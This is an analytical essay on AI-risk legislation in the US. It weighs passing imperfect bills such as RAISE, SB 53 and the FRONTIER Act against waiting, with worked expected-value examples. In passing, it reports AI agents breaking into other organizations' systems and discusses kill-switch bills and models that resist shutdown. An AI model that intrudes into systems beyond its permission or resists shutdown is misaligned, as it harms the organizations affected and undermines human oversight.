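# Whether doing something about AI risk is better than doing nothing

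## What each side claims

Governments worried about artificial intelligence can write new laws for it or leave it to existing laws, the courts and the companies that build it. The choice is hard because nobody knows how large the dangers are, and anyone drafting a law now has to guess what the technology will look like when the law takes effect. Many people who fear severe harm from AI conclude that an imperfect law is better than none. Critics answer that this reasoning would justify almost any law, and that hurried rules can reduce freedom and competition and sometimes make people less safe.

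Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues for acting in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He recalls that Congress left technology companies to regulate themselves over social media and over foreign interference online, and he counts both as failures. With AI, he writes, "we can't wait." *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, takes the opposite view and offers "a defense of doing less." It argues that forecasts of technology are too unreliable to legislate on, and that early statutes bring hidden harms, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the firms it should restrain. It holds that judges do better to extend general law to new technology one case at a time.

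Schiff's fears concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single one can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks online for its user. Newer models keep replacing the most capable ones, so legislators look for something they can count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An operation is one arithmetical step in training, so the threshold measures size and is only a rough guide to danger.

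Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, from mass casualties to human extinction. In *When AI is subject to less regulation than your fridge*, Richard Hermer, who was Britain's attorney general for two years, writes that AI could kill billions if people used it to design and deploy biological weapons, or if an AI system itself decided to get rid of humans. He treats this separately from the worry that AI will take away people's work and concentrate power in a few hands. He concedes that nobody knows the precise degree of risk, but he wants rigorous regulation immediately.

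### The politician's syllogism

Critics of that kind of urgency have a stock reply from the BBC television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*. In the 1988 episode "Power to the People", two senior civil servants, Sir Humphrey Appleby and his predecessor Sir Arnold Robinson, worry about the prime minister's plans to reform local government. They attribute the plans to politicians' logic: something must be done; this is something; therefore this must be done. They compare it to the reasoning of a man who knows that all cats have four legs, sees that his dog has four legs, and concludes that his dog is a cat.

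Both arguments fail in the same way. Cats may all have four legs, but so do other animals, and a real need for action may leave many possible actions open. To make the argument valid, a supporter would have to add that the proposed measure is better than the alternatives. People now call this the politician's syllogism. Members of the British Parliament have quoted it in debate, and the economist Paul Krugman used it in 2012 in an argument over the age at which Americans qualify for Medicare. In the original program, however, the speakers are Sir Humphrey and Sir Arnold, who dislike reform because it weakens the civil service's control of government. They might well have raised the same objection to a good plan.

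In 2026 the economist David Henderson used the line to criticize "We Must Act Now", a short statement from his own profession organized by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release of 13 July, *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signers hold that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They want economists, people in government and the heads of technology companies to start studying the economics of such powerful AI immediately, and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it to benefit society.

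The statement is about economic upheaval. The only risk the signers name is large-scale job displacement, and they don't mention weapons or extinction. They don't propose a tax, agency or statute. Lichtenberg (2026), who covered the release for *Fortune*, noted that the signers don't claim to have answers. Korinek still defended the urgency, arguing that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late."

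Henderson opens his reply with the syllogism, which he credits to *The Complete Yes Minister*, the book of the earlier series. He accepts the signers' first two claims. The third troubles him because the signers do not explain how policymakers would do the steering, and because "steer" sounds to him a lot like government control.

The complaint about the missing method is fair, but the syllogism fits badly. Its fallacy is the jump from "something" to "this", and the signers never make that jump because they propose no specific policy. Part of what they ask for is research, which puts nobody under government control. Henderson's point is stronger as a complaint that the call is too vague to evaluate. "Guardrails" could mean a duty to file a yearly report or an office that decides who may train a model, and a person could reasonably support the first but oppose the second.

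### What "something" can mean

Zoë Baird argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that when an industry's own engineers and executives warn that their products could cause catastrophe, "the debate about whether government needs to act should be over." Even if she is right that government needs to act, that doesn't establish what it should do. The proposals of 2026 differ enormously in how far they go.

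The lightest measures are transparency laws, which make developers disclose safety plans, test results or incidents but let them decide what to build, how to build it and when to release it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has proposed a law of this kind that would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers from retaliation, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

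Testing and auditing rules go further. A testing rule makes a developer examine a model for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and an audit rule brings in an outsider to check the work. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or even internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk." Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a working way to shut them down, and would let federal officials step in when a system causes harm, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill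 switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls for licensing, independent evaluation before release and legal authority to halt an activity. Under licensing, a company may not proceed until a public authority approves. The piece argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims when a chemical plant explodes, but money cannot make good the harm from a catastrophe on the largest scale, so the only option is control in advance.

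Some proposals go further than licensing and would stop the work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. According to lawyers at Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. The ban might cover existing systems, since OpenAI's agents broke into a system belonging to the company Hugging Face in July, but that depends largely on whether a model has to meet one criterion or all of them. Some campaigners want an international agreement to forbid superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, and they regard national transparency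 laws as a stopgap.

People who argue about "regulating AI" often have different points on this scale in mind, so a supporter of whistleblower protection and an opponent of licensing may disagree about very little. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *It's time to bring reason to emotional AI debates* against limits on the models themselves and against burdensome licensing or audit regimes, which it expects to favor large incumbents such as OpenAI over newcomers. That objection applies to the middle and heavy end of the scale and hardly at all to Fiefia's bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono fears "heavy-handed" legislation but also asks for light-touch rules that address the core concerns.

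"Doing nothing" can mean more than one thing. If legislators don't adopt a measure, existing law still applies, as does whatever companies do voluntarily. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, Chisholm criticizes the rush of new bills and offers existing law as the answer. Lina Khan also starts from existing law in *Slippery slop*, and wants officials to immediately enforce product liability, negligence law and bans on unfair or deceptive business practices against AI executives. But she also asks Congress for mandatory testing, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest firms.

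The technology industry's main trade argument is also for legislation. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard in place of many state ones. This would require preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Fiefia objects to a proposed federal provision that would restrict the states for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI," as he told Keith's panel. Each man considers the kind of legislation the other wants dangerous.

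### The line-up in late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for regulation while President Trump and Congress held back, as PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Trump objects that rules could slow the United States in its race with China, according to McQue, in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027, with 56 of 100 Senate seats by the count in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Public First, funded by Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei and other safety advocates, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favor stricter rules, and Leading the Future, backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million on those who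 favor lighter ones, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The split is not strictly along party lines, since Republicans have co-written the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and a new House caucus on AI safety has chairs from both parties. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side, and Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost.

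### What the argument needs

A supporter who argues from alarm about AI risk to a particular bill needs four premises: inaction is dangerous, the bill would help, its drawbacks are bearable, and people can correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

An essay on the legal site Lawfare uses a thought experiment to argue that inaction is dangerous. Government scientists report that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. They cannot quantify the risk, but most researchers in the field think the technology is remarkably dangerous. The government must decide whether to regulate it or do nothing because the risk is uncertain. Many opponents of AI bills would dispute that AI fits this description. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a paper critical of their position, quotes an open letter to California's governor about SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that he vetoed. In the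 letter, Representative Zoe Lofgren and others said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

Even if a danger is real, not every remedy is useful. Bill Gates, in remarks that Giella reports, wants mandatory monitoring of AI systems but dismisses the debate about kill switches, because systems do not yet seize computers and resist being turned off. If he is right, the second premise fails for a bill requiring kill switches but may hold for one requiring monitoring. The second and third premises also tend to be hard to satisfy together. A duty to publish a safety plan imposes little burden, but its supporters have to explain how a document prevents a catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence would plainly prevent some things if governments could enforce it, but its supporters have to defend losing whatever good the technology would have done. Smaller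 burdens matter too. Schruers warns that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most, and that some may withdraw from a state altogether.

The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) calls the choice between bad rules and dangerous inaction a fallacy, because it assumes that lawmakers get only one attempt, when people can change regulations once they know more. Ramzanali and Lenhart, in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), are more wary of quick fixes, although they want a new agency and mandatory safety testing. They compare hasty technology policy to the shortcuts programmers take on a deadline, which make each new feature harder to add until the programmers have to stop and rebuild.

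## Choosing between an imperfect bill and a better one later

The politician's syllogism leaves out any comparison between the proposed measure and the alternatives. A higher estimate of the danger doesn't supply that comparison, because it makes every useful measure more valuable without showing which measures are useful.

The argument for passing a bill works if the bill is better than both what would happen without it and every realistic alternative. People who oppose a bill often have a better one in mind that no legislature has agreed to pass, and they can't fairly compare the two as if both were available. Turning down a bill in the hope of a better one is a gamble whose value depends on how good the better bill would be, how likely it is to pass, and what could go wrong in the meantime.

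American lawyers have argued about this choice since 2024, mostly over California's bill SB 1047 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

### Salib's case for the bill in hand

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. It covered developers that spend at least $100 million on training. They would have to write and publish a safety protocol for their most powerful models, and they could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Under the bill's definition, a critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do damage worth $1 billion or more. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the AI system itself that would be a crime if a person did it. The state's attorney general could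 seek up to $10 million in penalties for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, defended the bill in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He thinks many AI regulations are badly written and misguided, and he was writing to other skeptics. He was puzzled that several writers, including Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, agreed that AI might soon cause disasters and that narrow laws against such disasters were justified, but then opposed each such law as it came up.

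Salib argues that the critics' complaints would apply to almost any law. Every statute contains some vague words, every regulator is short of money and may choose its cases badly, and any fine or reporting duty weighs more on a small company than on a large one. Critics can't use such complaints to tell a good bill from a bad one unless they compare bills, and Salib thinks RAISE and SB 1047 compare well. Both exempt companies that spend less than $100 million on training, let developers choose their own safeguards, forbid private lawsuits and cap penalties. When critics called SB 1047's definition of a disaster vague, its sponsors narrowed it to exclude cases where a model merely repeated information that anyone could find online.

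All three critics preferred federal law. Salib replied that this was a reason to reject a state bill only if the critic could describe a better federal one and had some grounds to expect Congress to offer it. He found little of either. He suspected that they, like him, thought the average AI bill was terrible, so he asked why a random bill from Congress would be better than New York's. He also thought Congress would do nothing about AI safety for years. President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's AI order, which had no binding safety rules, and the House was promoting a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal safety law to replace them.

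The remaining worry was that fifty states would pass conflicting laws. Salib pointed out that no state had yet enacted a law against catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not conflict with anything. Other states could copy RAISE more easily than they could write their own. If bad state laws did multiply, Congress could preempt them then.

The argument depends mostly on its middle step. Even if every complaint against RAISE applied only to RAISE, passing it could still be right, as long as it improved on the baseline and nothing better was coming. The first step is weaker than it looks, because an objection that applies to every law may still be sound. If every state would enforce an AI statute badly, that could be a reason for no state to pass one.

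The last two steps are also in some tension. Salib expected Congress to be unable or unwilling to legislate on AI safety, yet he relied on it to step in if state laws caused problems. He could answer that Congress finds it easier to block state rules than to write its own, which looked plausible in June 2025.

### What the critics had said

Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, doubted that the fines would deter the right companies. A rich laboratory could treat $10 million as a cost of doing business, while a smaller one might not survive it. He also expected an understaffed attorney general's office to pursue smaller laboratories, which have fewer lawyers and less experience with compliance. Both effects would favor the largest companies, which are the most likely to build dangerous models. As evidence that regulators may lack the capacity to enforce such laws,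 he noted that California's privacy agency missed important deadlines for writing its rules and delayed enforcing some of them, and that an adviser in the European Parliament doubted that governments short of money would spend it on enforcing the EU's AI Act.

Some of Frazier's other objections wouldn't apply to every law. RAISE required developers to take "reasonable" precautions when researchers had not agreed on what those were. State judges, few of whom have any training in AI, would decide first, and later courts might feel bound to repeat their mistakes. A law that only required developers to publish their plans would largely avoid this problem, since a judge can tell whether a company has published a document. Salib considers flexible wording an advantage while nobody knows which precautions are best. Both may be right, because a standard that is flexible when the legislature passes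 it can become rigid as precedents accumulate.

Frazier also objected that the bill required yearly outside audits when few people were qualified to do them. If several states copied the bill and their courts interpreted it differently, he expected laboratories to need a separate auditor for each state. Another Lawfare essay also predicts that laboratories would need different auditors in different states, using different standards.

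He concluded that RAISE risked doing more harm than good, in part because an onerous law might push bad actors to other jurisdictions or toward foreign models. This is a more serious objection than saying a better bill is possible, because if RAISE is worse than passing nothing, the lack of a better bill is no reason to pass it. Salib answers this objection only indirectly, by arguing that the duties were too light to do much damage.

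Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, argued that RAISE was wrong to treat AI models as the main place to prevent harm. Salib's first step doesn't address this objection. If Rinehart is right, better drafting wouldn't fix RAISE, but a law aimed at something other than models could avoid the objection.

Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) published *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, about the other bill, SB 1047, exactly a year before Salib's essay. As it then stood, SB 1047 would have created a new state regulator and required developers of the most expensive models to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that the models could not cause a mass-casualty event or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Ball and Rozenshtein asked what it would mean for a model to "cause" such damage, and whether OpenAI would have caused an attack on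 an American power plant if a Russian speaker had used ChatGPT to write a deceptive email to the plant. They also doubted that California, with a $60 billion budget deficit and civil-service salaries, could hire people able to oversee the technology, or that state legislators without access to classified intelligence could weigh safety against national security.

The argument they considered most fundamental was that the nation should decide, not California. Most of the leading laboratories are in California, so its legislature could in effect set AI policy for the whole country, though most Americans have no vote there. They conceded that SB 1047 would be "a good bet" for anyone already convinced that catastrophe was likely and near, and that preventing it was worth the delay to useful AI. But they thought people disagreed about the size of the risk, and that the disagreement should be settled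 nationally.

A federal statute would meet this complaint, but Congress had not provided one. Ball and Rozenshtein answered that Congress had considered the question and declined to legislate. A bipartisan Senate group had studied AI for a year and then recommended $32 billion of research spending and the enforcement of existing laws, with only a vague instruction to consider when testing might be needed. In *The Hill*, Ball inferred that federal policymakers had deliberately chosen not to regulate models because they feared harming innovation, and that a state therefore had no gap to fill.

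It was fair in 2024 to read Congress's silence on model rules as a national decision, but the same reasoning later worked against those who used it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. If silence counts as a national decision, a nearly unanimous vote to leave the states alone ought to count as one too.

The critics had also anticipated Salib's suggestion that Congress could preempt later. They argued that AI companies commit investments years in advance, so a few years under bad state rules could do damage that a later federal law wouldn't undo. In the meantime, they mostly offered preemption itself. Ball helped draft a federal bill against state laws of this kind, according to *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, an essay by one of his co-authors. Frazier has since proposed expiry dates and regular reviews for AI laws in general, in *Good Policymaking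 in the Age of AI*. Neither is a bill against catastrophic risk that a legislature could have passed in place of RAISE, so Salib's challenge to the critics mostly stands.

### What happened to the bills

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 also selects developers partly by the size of their models, so it hardly met his stated objection. The main change was that it demanded less of developers. They have to publish their safety frameworks and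 report serious incidents, but they don't have to swear that a model can't cause a disaster.

Salib had warned that when bills like SB 1047 fail, the likely result is a worse law or none. California went a year without a law and then passed a lighter one. People who thought SB 1047 excessive could say that waiting had worked, but those who wanted developers to be liable for reckless releases got a law a year later that didn't include that liability.

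Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described New York's RAISE Act as "arguably more ambitious" than SB 53. One industry campaign group alone had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's entire text with SB 53's, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The amendments moved New York's law much closer to California's. Some differences remained, including New York's stronger state oversight and shorter reporting deadline, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining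 that one occurred, according to the signing memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

So the bill that Salib defended and Frazier attacked never took effect in the form they had debated. Both had treated the choice as one between this bill and a later law, but the governor could also negotiate changes to the text. In June 2025 RAISE would have been the country's first law of its kind. By December California already required much the same disclosures from much the same companies, so signing RAISE added less than it would have in June.

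Salib's forecast about copying has held up well, although New York was the state that did the copying. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that RAISE harmonizes with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork. Illinois followed with its own act, and Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes its transparency provisions as substantially identical to California's. But the additions to this common core differ. Illinois added audits, and a Utah bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia would have added child-protection plans for popular chatbots. The Utah bill cleared a House committee without dissent but later died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House had written to the senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable".

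The same laws give Frazier some support. Bullock studies catastrophic risk and favors regulation, yet he reports that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. He also expects problems with the Illinois audits, because companies pay their own auditors and the act sets only general standards, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being undemanding. Frazier had predicted long, empty reports, and he was right about the lack of substance, although xAI's report is short.

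### Federal law, and the option to preempt later

Salib expected no federal safety law soon, and eighteen months later Congress had not passed one. He was less accurate about what Congress could draft. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Bullock calls it the best federal framework yet proposed. The federal agency in charge, unlike Illinois, could write detailed rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and revoke their licenses.

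This bill's history doesn't quite support the critics of 2025 if they say it was the better bill they had been waiting for. Some of its transparency provisions repeat SB 53 almost word for word, so a state law that they would have preempted supplied part of the text. Trahan also attributed her support to Anthropic's April announcement of the Mythos model and its hacking abilities, a shock that nobody who rejected RAISE in June 2025 could have planned on.

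Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because for three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. When applying comparable clauses, courts have tended to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On that reading, the draft would displace a Texas ban on building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and it might displace state rules on children's chatbots that companies can satisfy only by changing how they train a model. Bullock worried more about losing the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks grow. He correctly applies the repaired premise by comparing the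 bill with a baseline that includes future state laws, and he finds that a good framework can still leave the country worse off.

Preempting state laws later has proved harder than Salib suggested. The 2025 ban went through several revisions, and Senator Marsha Blackburn ended up opposing a five-year compromise she had co-sponsored, according to the Center for American Progress. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order drew objections from both parties and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order can't block states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws it considers too burdensome (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026),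 but neither that request nor the earlier efforts produced a statute.

Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). That supports Ball and Rozenshtein's warning against holding preemption in reserve. But in the one clear retreat from a state AI law, the state changed course itself, without needing Congress. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 act with a lighter one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new act dropped important safety and testing requirements, and people will disagree about whether the change was an improvement.

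Nobody has a good estimate of what a patchwork of state laws costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, of which the association counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is almost no use for estimating the cost of two or three similar laws on catastrophic risk.

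### Putting numbers on the choice

A calculation with illustrative numbers, which nobody has measured, shows what the two sides need to disagree about. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2 percentage points a year for five years, or about 10 points in all. The bill on offer would cut that risk by 10%, or 0.2 points a year and 1.0 point over the five years. A better bill would cut it by 30%, but couldn't arrive for two years, so it would cut 0.6 points a year for three years, or 1.8 points. If the better bill has only a 20% chance of passing, waiting for it gives an average reduction of 0.36 points, compared with 1.0 point from the bill on offer.

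The bill on offer wins easily, even though the other is three times as strong. Waiting wins only if the better bill's chance of passing exceeds 1.0 divided by 1.8, or about 56%. That threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Bill on offer saves | Better bill saves if it passes | Waiting wins if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.8 | 56% |
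| Risk climbs steadily from 0 to 4 points a year | 1.0 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Better bill cuts risk by 90% | 1.0 | 5.4 | 19% |
| Bill on offer cuts risk by only 1% | 0.1 | 1.8 | 6% |
| Better bill takes four years | 1.0 | 0.6 | Never |

Salib's position is close to the first row, with a very low chance that the better bill passes. People who want a ban on superintelligence are often closer to the third or fourth row. They think a transparency law would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction and a ban would reduce it a great deal, so even a slim chance of a ban can outweigh a certain transparency law. Someone who expects the danger to come late loses less by waiting, because the years without a law are safer than the years that follow.

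To account for Frazier's worry, let *b* be the chance that the bill on offer backfires and raises the risk by as much as its supporters meant to cut it. Its expected value is (1 − *b*) × 1.0 − *b* × 1.0 = 1 − 2*b* points. The better bill is still worth 0.36, so waiting is better if *b* exceeds 0.32, but the current bill is worse than doing nothing only if *b* exceeds 0.5. Between those values, the current bill is better than nothing but worse than waiting, which people overlook when they ask only whether a bill beats doing nothing.

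The calculation assumes that the better bill can't backfire. If it is just as likely to backfire as the bill on offer, its value falls in the same proportion, to 0.36 × (1 − 2*b*), and the bill on offer is still worth more whenever either is worth passing. Frazier therefore has to show that a later federal law would be less likely to backfire than RAISE, not just that RAISE might backfire. His complaints about state courts and understaffed state offices give some support to that claim, so they help his case more than his complaints about fines do.

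The calculations include only the risk of catastrophe. A law that delays useful medicines or drives out small firms also does harm, which a supporter has to subtract from its benefits. Ball and Rozenshtein would also reject the initial assumption of 2 points a year, since they regard the size of the risk as the question in dispute.

### Whether a weak law helps or blocks a stronger one

Legislatures can pass a weak law and strengthen it later, but the example so far has assumed that passing one bill rules out the other. Suppose instead that the better bill has a chance *q* of replacing the weak law after two years. The weak law saves 1.0 point if it stays in force for all five years, and the replacement would add another 1.2, so passing the weak law is worth 1.0 + 1.2*q*. If *q* is 20%, as before, passing the weak law is worth 1.24 points, compared with 0.36 for waiting.

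Passing a weak law could make a strong one less likely. Suppose the strong bill would have a 70% chance of passing if legislators rejected the weak one, so that waiting is worth 1.26 points. The weak law is then worth passing as long as it leaves the strong bill with at least a 22% chance, because the weak law does some good every year, including the first two.

A weak law could make a stronger one less likely in two obvious ways. First, campaigners who spend time on a disclosure rule have less time to work for a ban. This matters for an organization deciding what to work on, but hardly at all for one that only endorses a bill. Supporters of SB 53 and RAISE did not have to abandon a stronger bill to back them. Second, legislators who have passed one AI law may feel that they have dealt with the subject.

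The evidence doesn't settle whether passing a weak bill makes a stronger one more likely. One reason to think it might is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a bigger one. But when Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of experiments in 1983, the results were mixed, and some pointed the other way. Those experiments also tested individuals answering requests, so they are a poor guide to how a legislature behaves. Historically, weak laws have sometimes come before strong ones, but a change in public opinion could have produced both.

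There is evidence for both sides in the AI laws. Illinois's law and the federal draft both build on text from SB 53 and add audits, and the federal draft also adds an agency to supervise them. A weak law seems to have made stronger ones easier to write. But because of SB 53, Hochul also had a lighter text to substitute for New York's more ambitious bill. Without it, she might have signed something stronger or vetoed the bill, and there is no way to tell which.

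Bullock gives a better reason for starting early, one that doesn't depend on psychology. If AI becomes dangerous enough to need serious regulation, the federal government will have to do the regulating, and it can't hire and train competent staff in a few months. An agency that has spent years reading safety plans and licensing auditors would be better able to enforce a stricter law. Even if the Commerce Department did the job badly at first, he thinks officials would already have the legal powers when they became willing to use them. This argument depends on Congress funding the agency and on the agency learning from the work.

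The danger that a law will block better ones is clearest when it forbids stronger laws outright. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act, narrowed the preemption clause in July 2026 to cover only new state duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An emergency order would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary of commerce would have to justify the order at a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This process would replace the kind of improvisation Bullock criticized in June, when the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. The House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER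 Act* (2026).

On 19 November Trahan proposed to turn its preemption clause into a floor, so that the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. According to Keith, Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to go further and match the strongest state protections in federal law. A floor removes Bullock's main objection, since the states could add to a federal law that turned out to be too weak. But it also gives the industry less of the uniformity it wanted, and somebody would have to decide which of two different laws protects people more.

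For people who opposed the June draft, holding out has so far produced a better text, but it may also have made the bill less likely to pass. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan may go ahead without him, although the bill will need Republican votes in the Senate.

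## What happens when no new law is passed

Every comparison in the last section started from a figure for the risk with no new law. That figure depends on what already restrains developers. Courts can make them pay for harm, existing regulators can police AI in their own fields, customers and investors can take their money elsewhere, and many companies have made public promises about safety. State AI laws also count when the proposed bill is federal.

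Anyone who leaves existing restraints, such as courts and company safeguards, out of the baseline will overstate what a bill would add. People can also count these restraints twice, by estimating the risk with them in place and then citing them again as a reason to reject the bill.

### The restraints that already exist

A developer that expects to pay for the damage its systems do has a reason to prevent it. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so no official has to know in advance which ones work. A victim can sue a company for negligence if it took less care than a reasonable one would have, and a state attorney general can sue over deceptive business practices. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney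 General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

Liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. Spending $20 billion to remove the risk would therefore be a bad investment for the shareholders, even though it would spare the public far more than that in expected damage.

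In *Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman argues for leaving AI to agencies that already know a field, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices. He notes that no single regulator oversees every product that uses electricity. The agencies would judge results rather than how developers build models. The FDA has already worked out how to approve devices whose algorithms change. Furman also wants regulators to weigh the risks of AI against the harm of delaying it, including cancer deaths from slower drug discovery, and to compare machines with people, since human drivers also crash. He expects that big companies could capture a new agency for all AI.

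His approach suits products that have an obvious regulator, but if a general-purpose model does damage during its developer's own tests, it is less clear which regulator is responsible. Britain has relied on sector regulators, and an opinion piece, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, says some sectors have none. Three British regulators told a parliamentary committee that the technology was changing faster than traditional regulation could, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been frozen for over a decade. The piece is advocacy by a parliamentarian promoting an AI bill, and regulators usually tell committees they need more money. Still, a regulator without staff or expertise is a weak restraint even if its legal powers are adequate.

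Markets can punish carelessness when the buyer bears the harm. A hospital that gets wrong answers from a model can switch to another one. But the victims of an AI accident may not be customers, and investors reward speed as well as safety. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that counted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI #192*, by the blogger thezvi, noted in late October that Anthropic's growth had picked up again after a new model. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public that same week. Three months earlier it had admitted that its models broke into three organizations, which doesn't seem to have driven many customers away.

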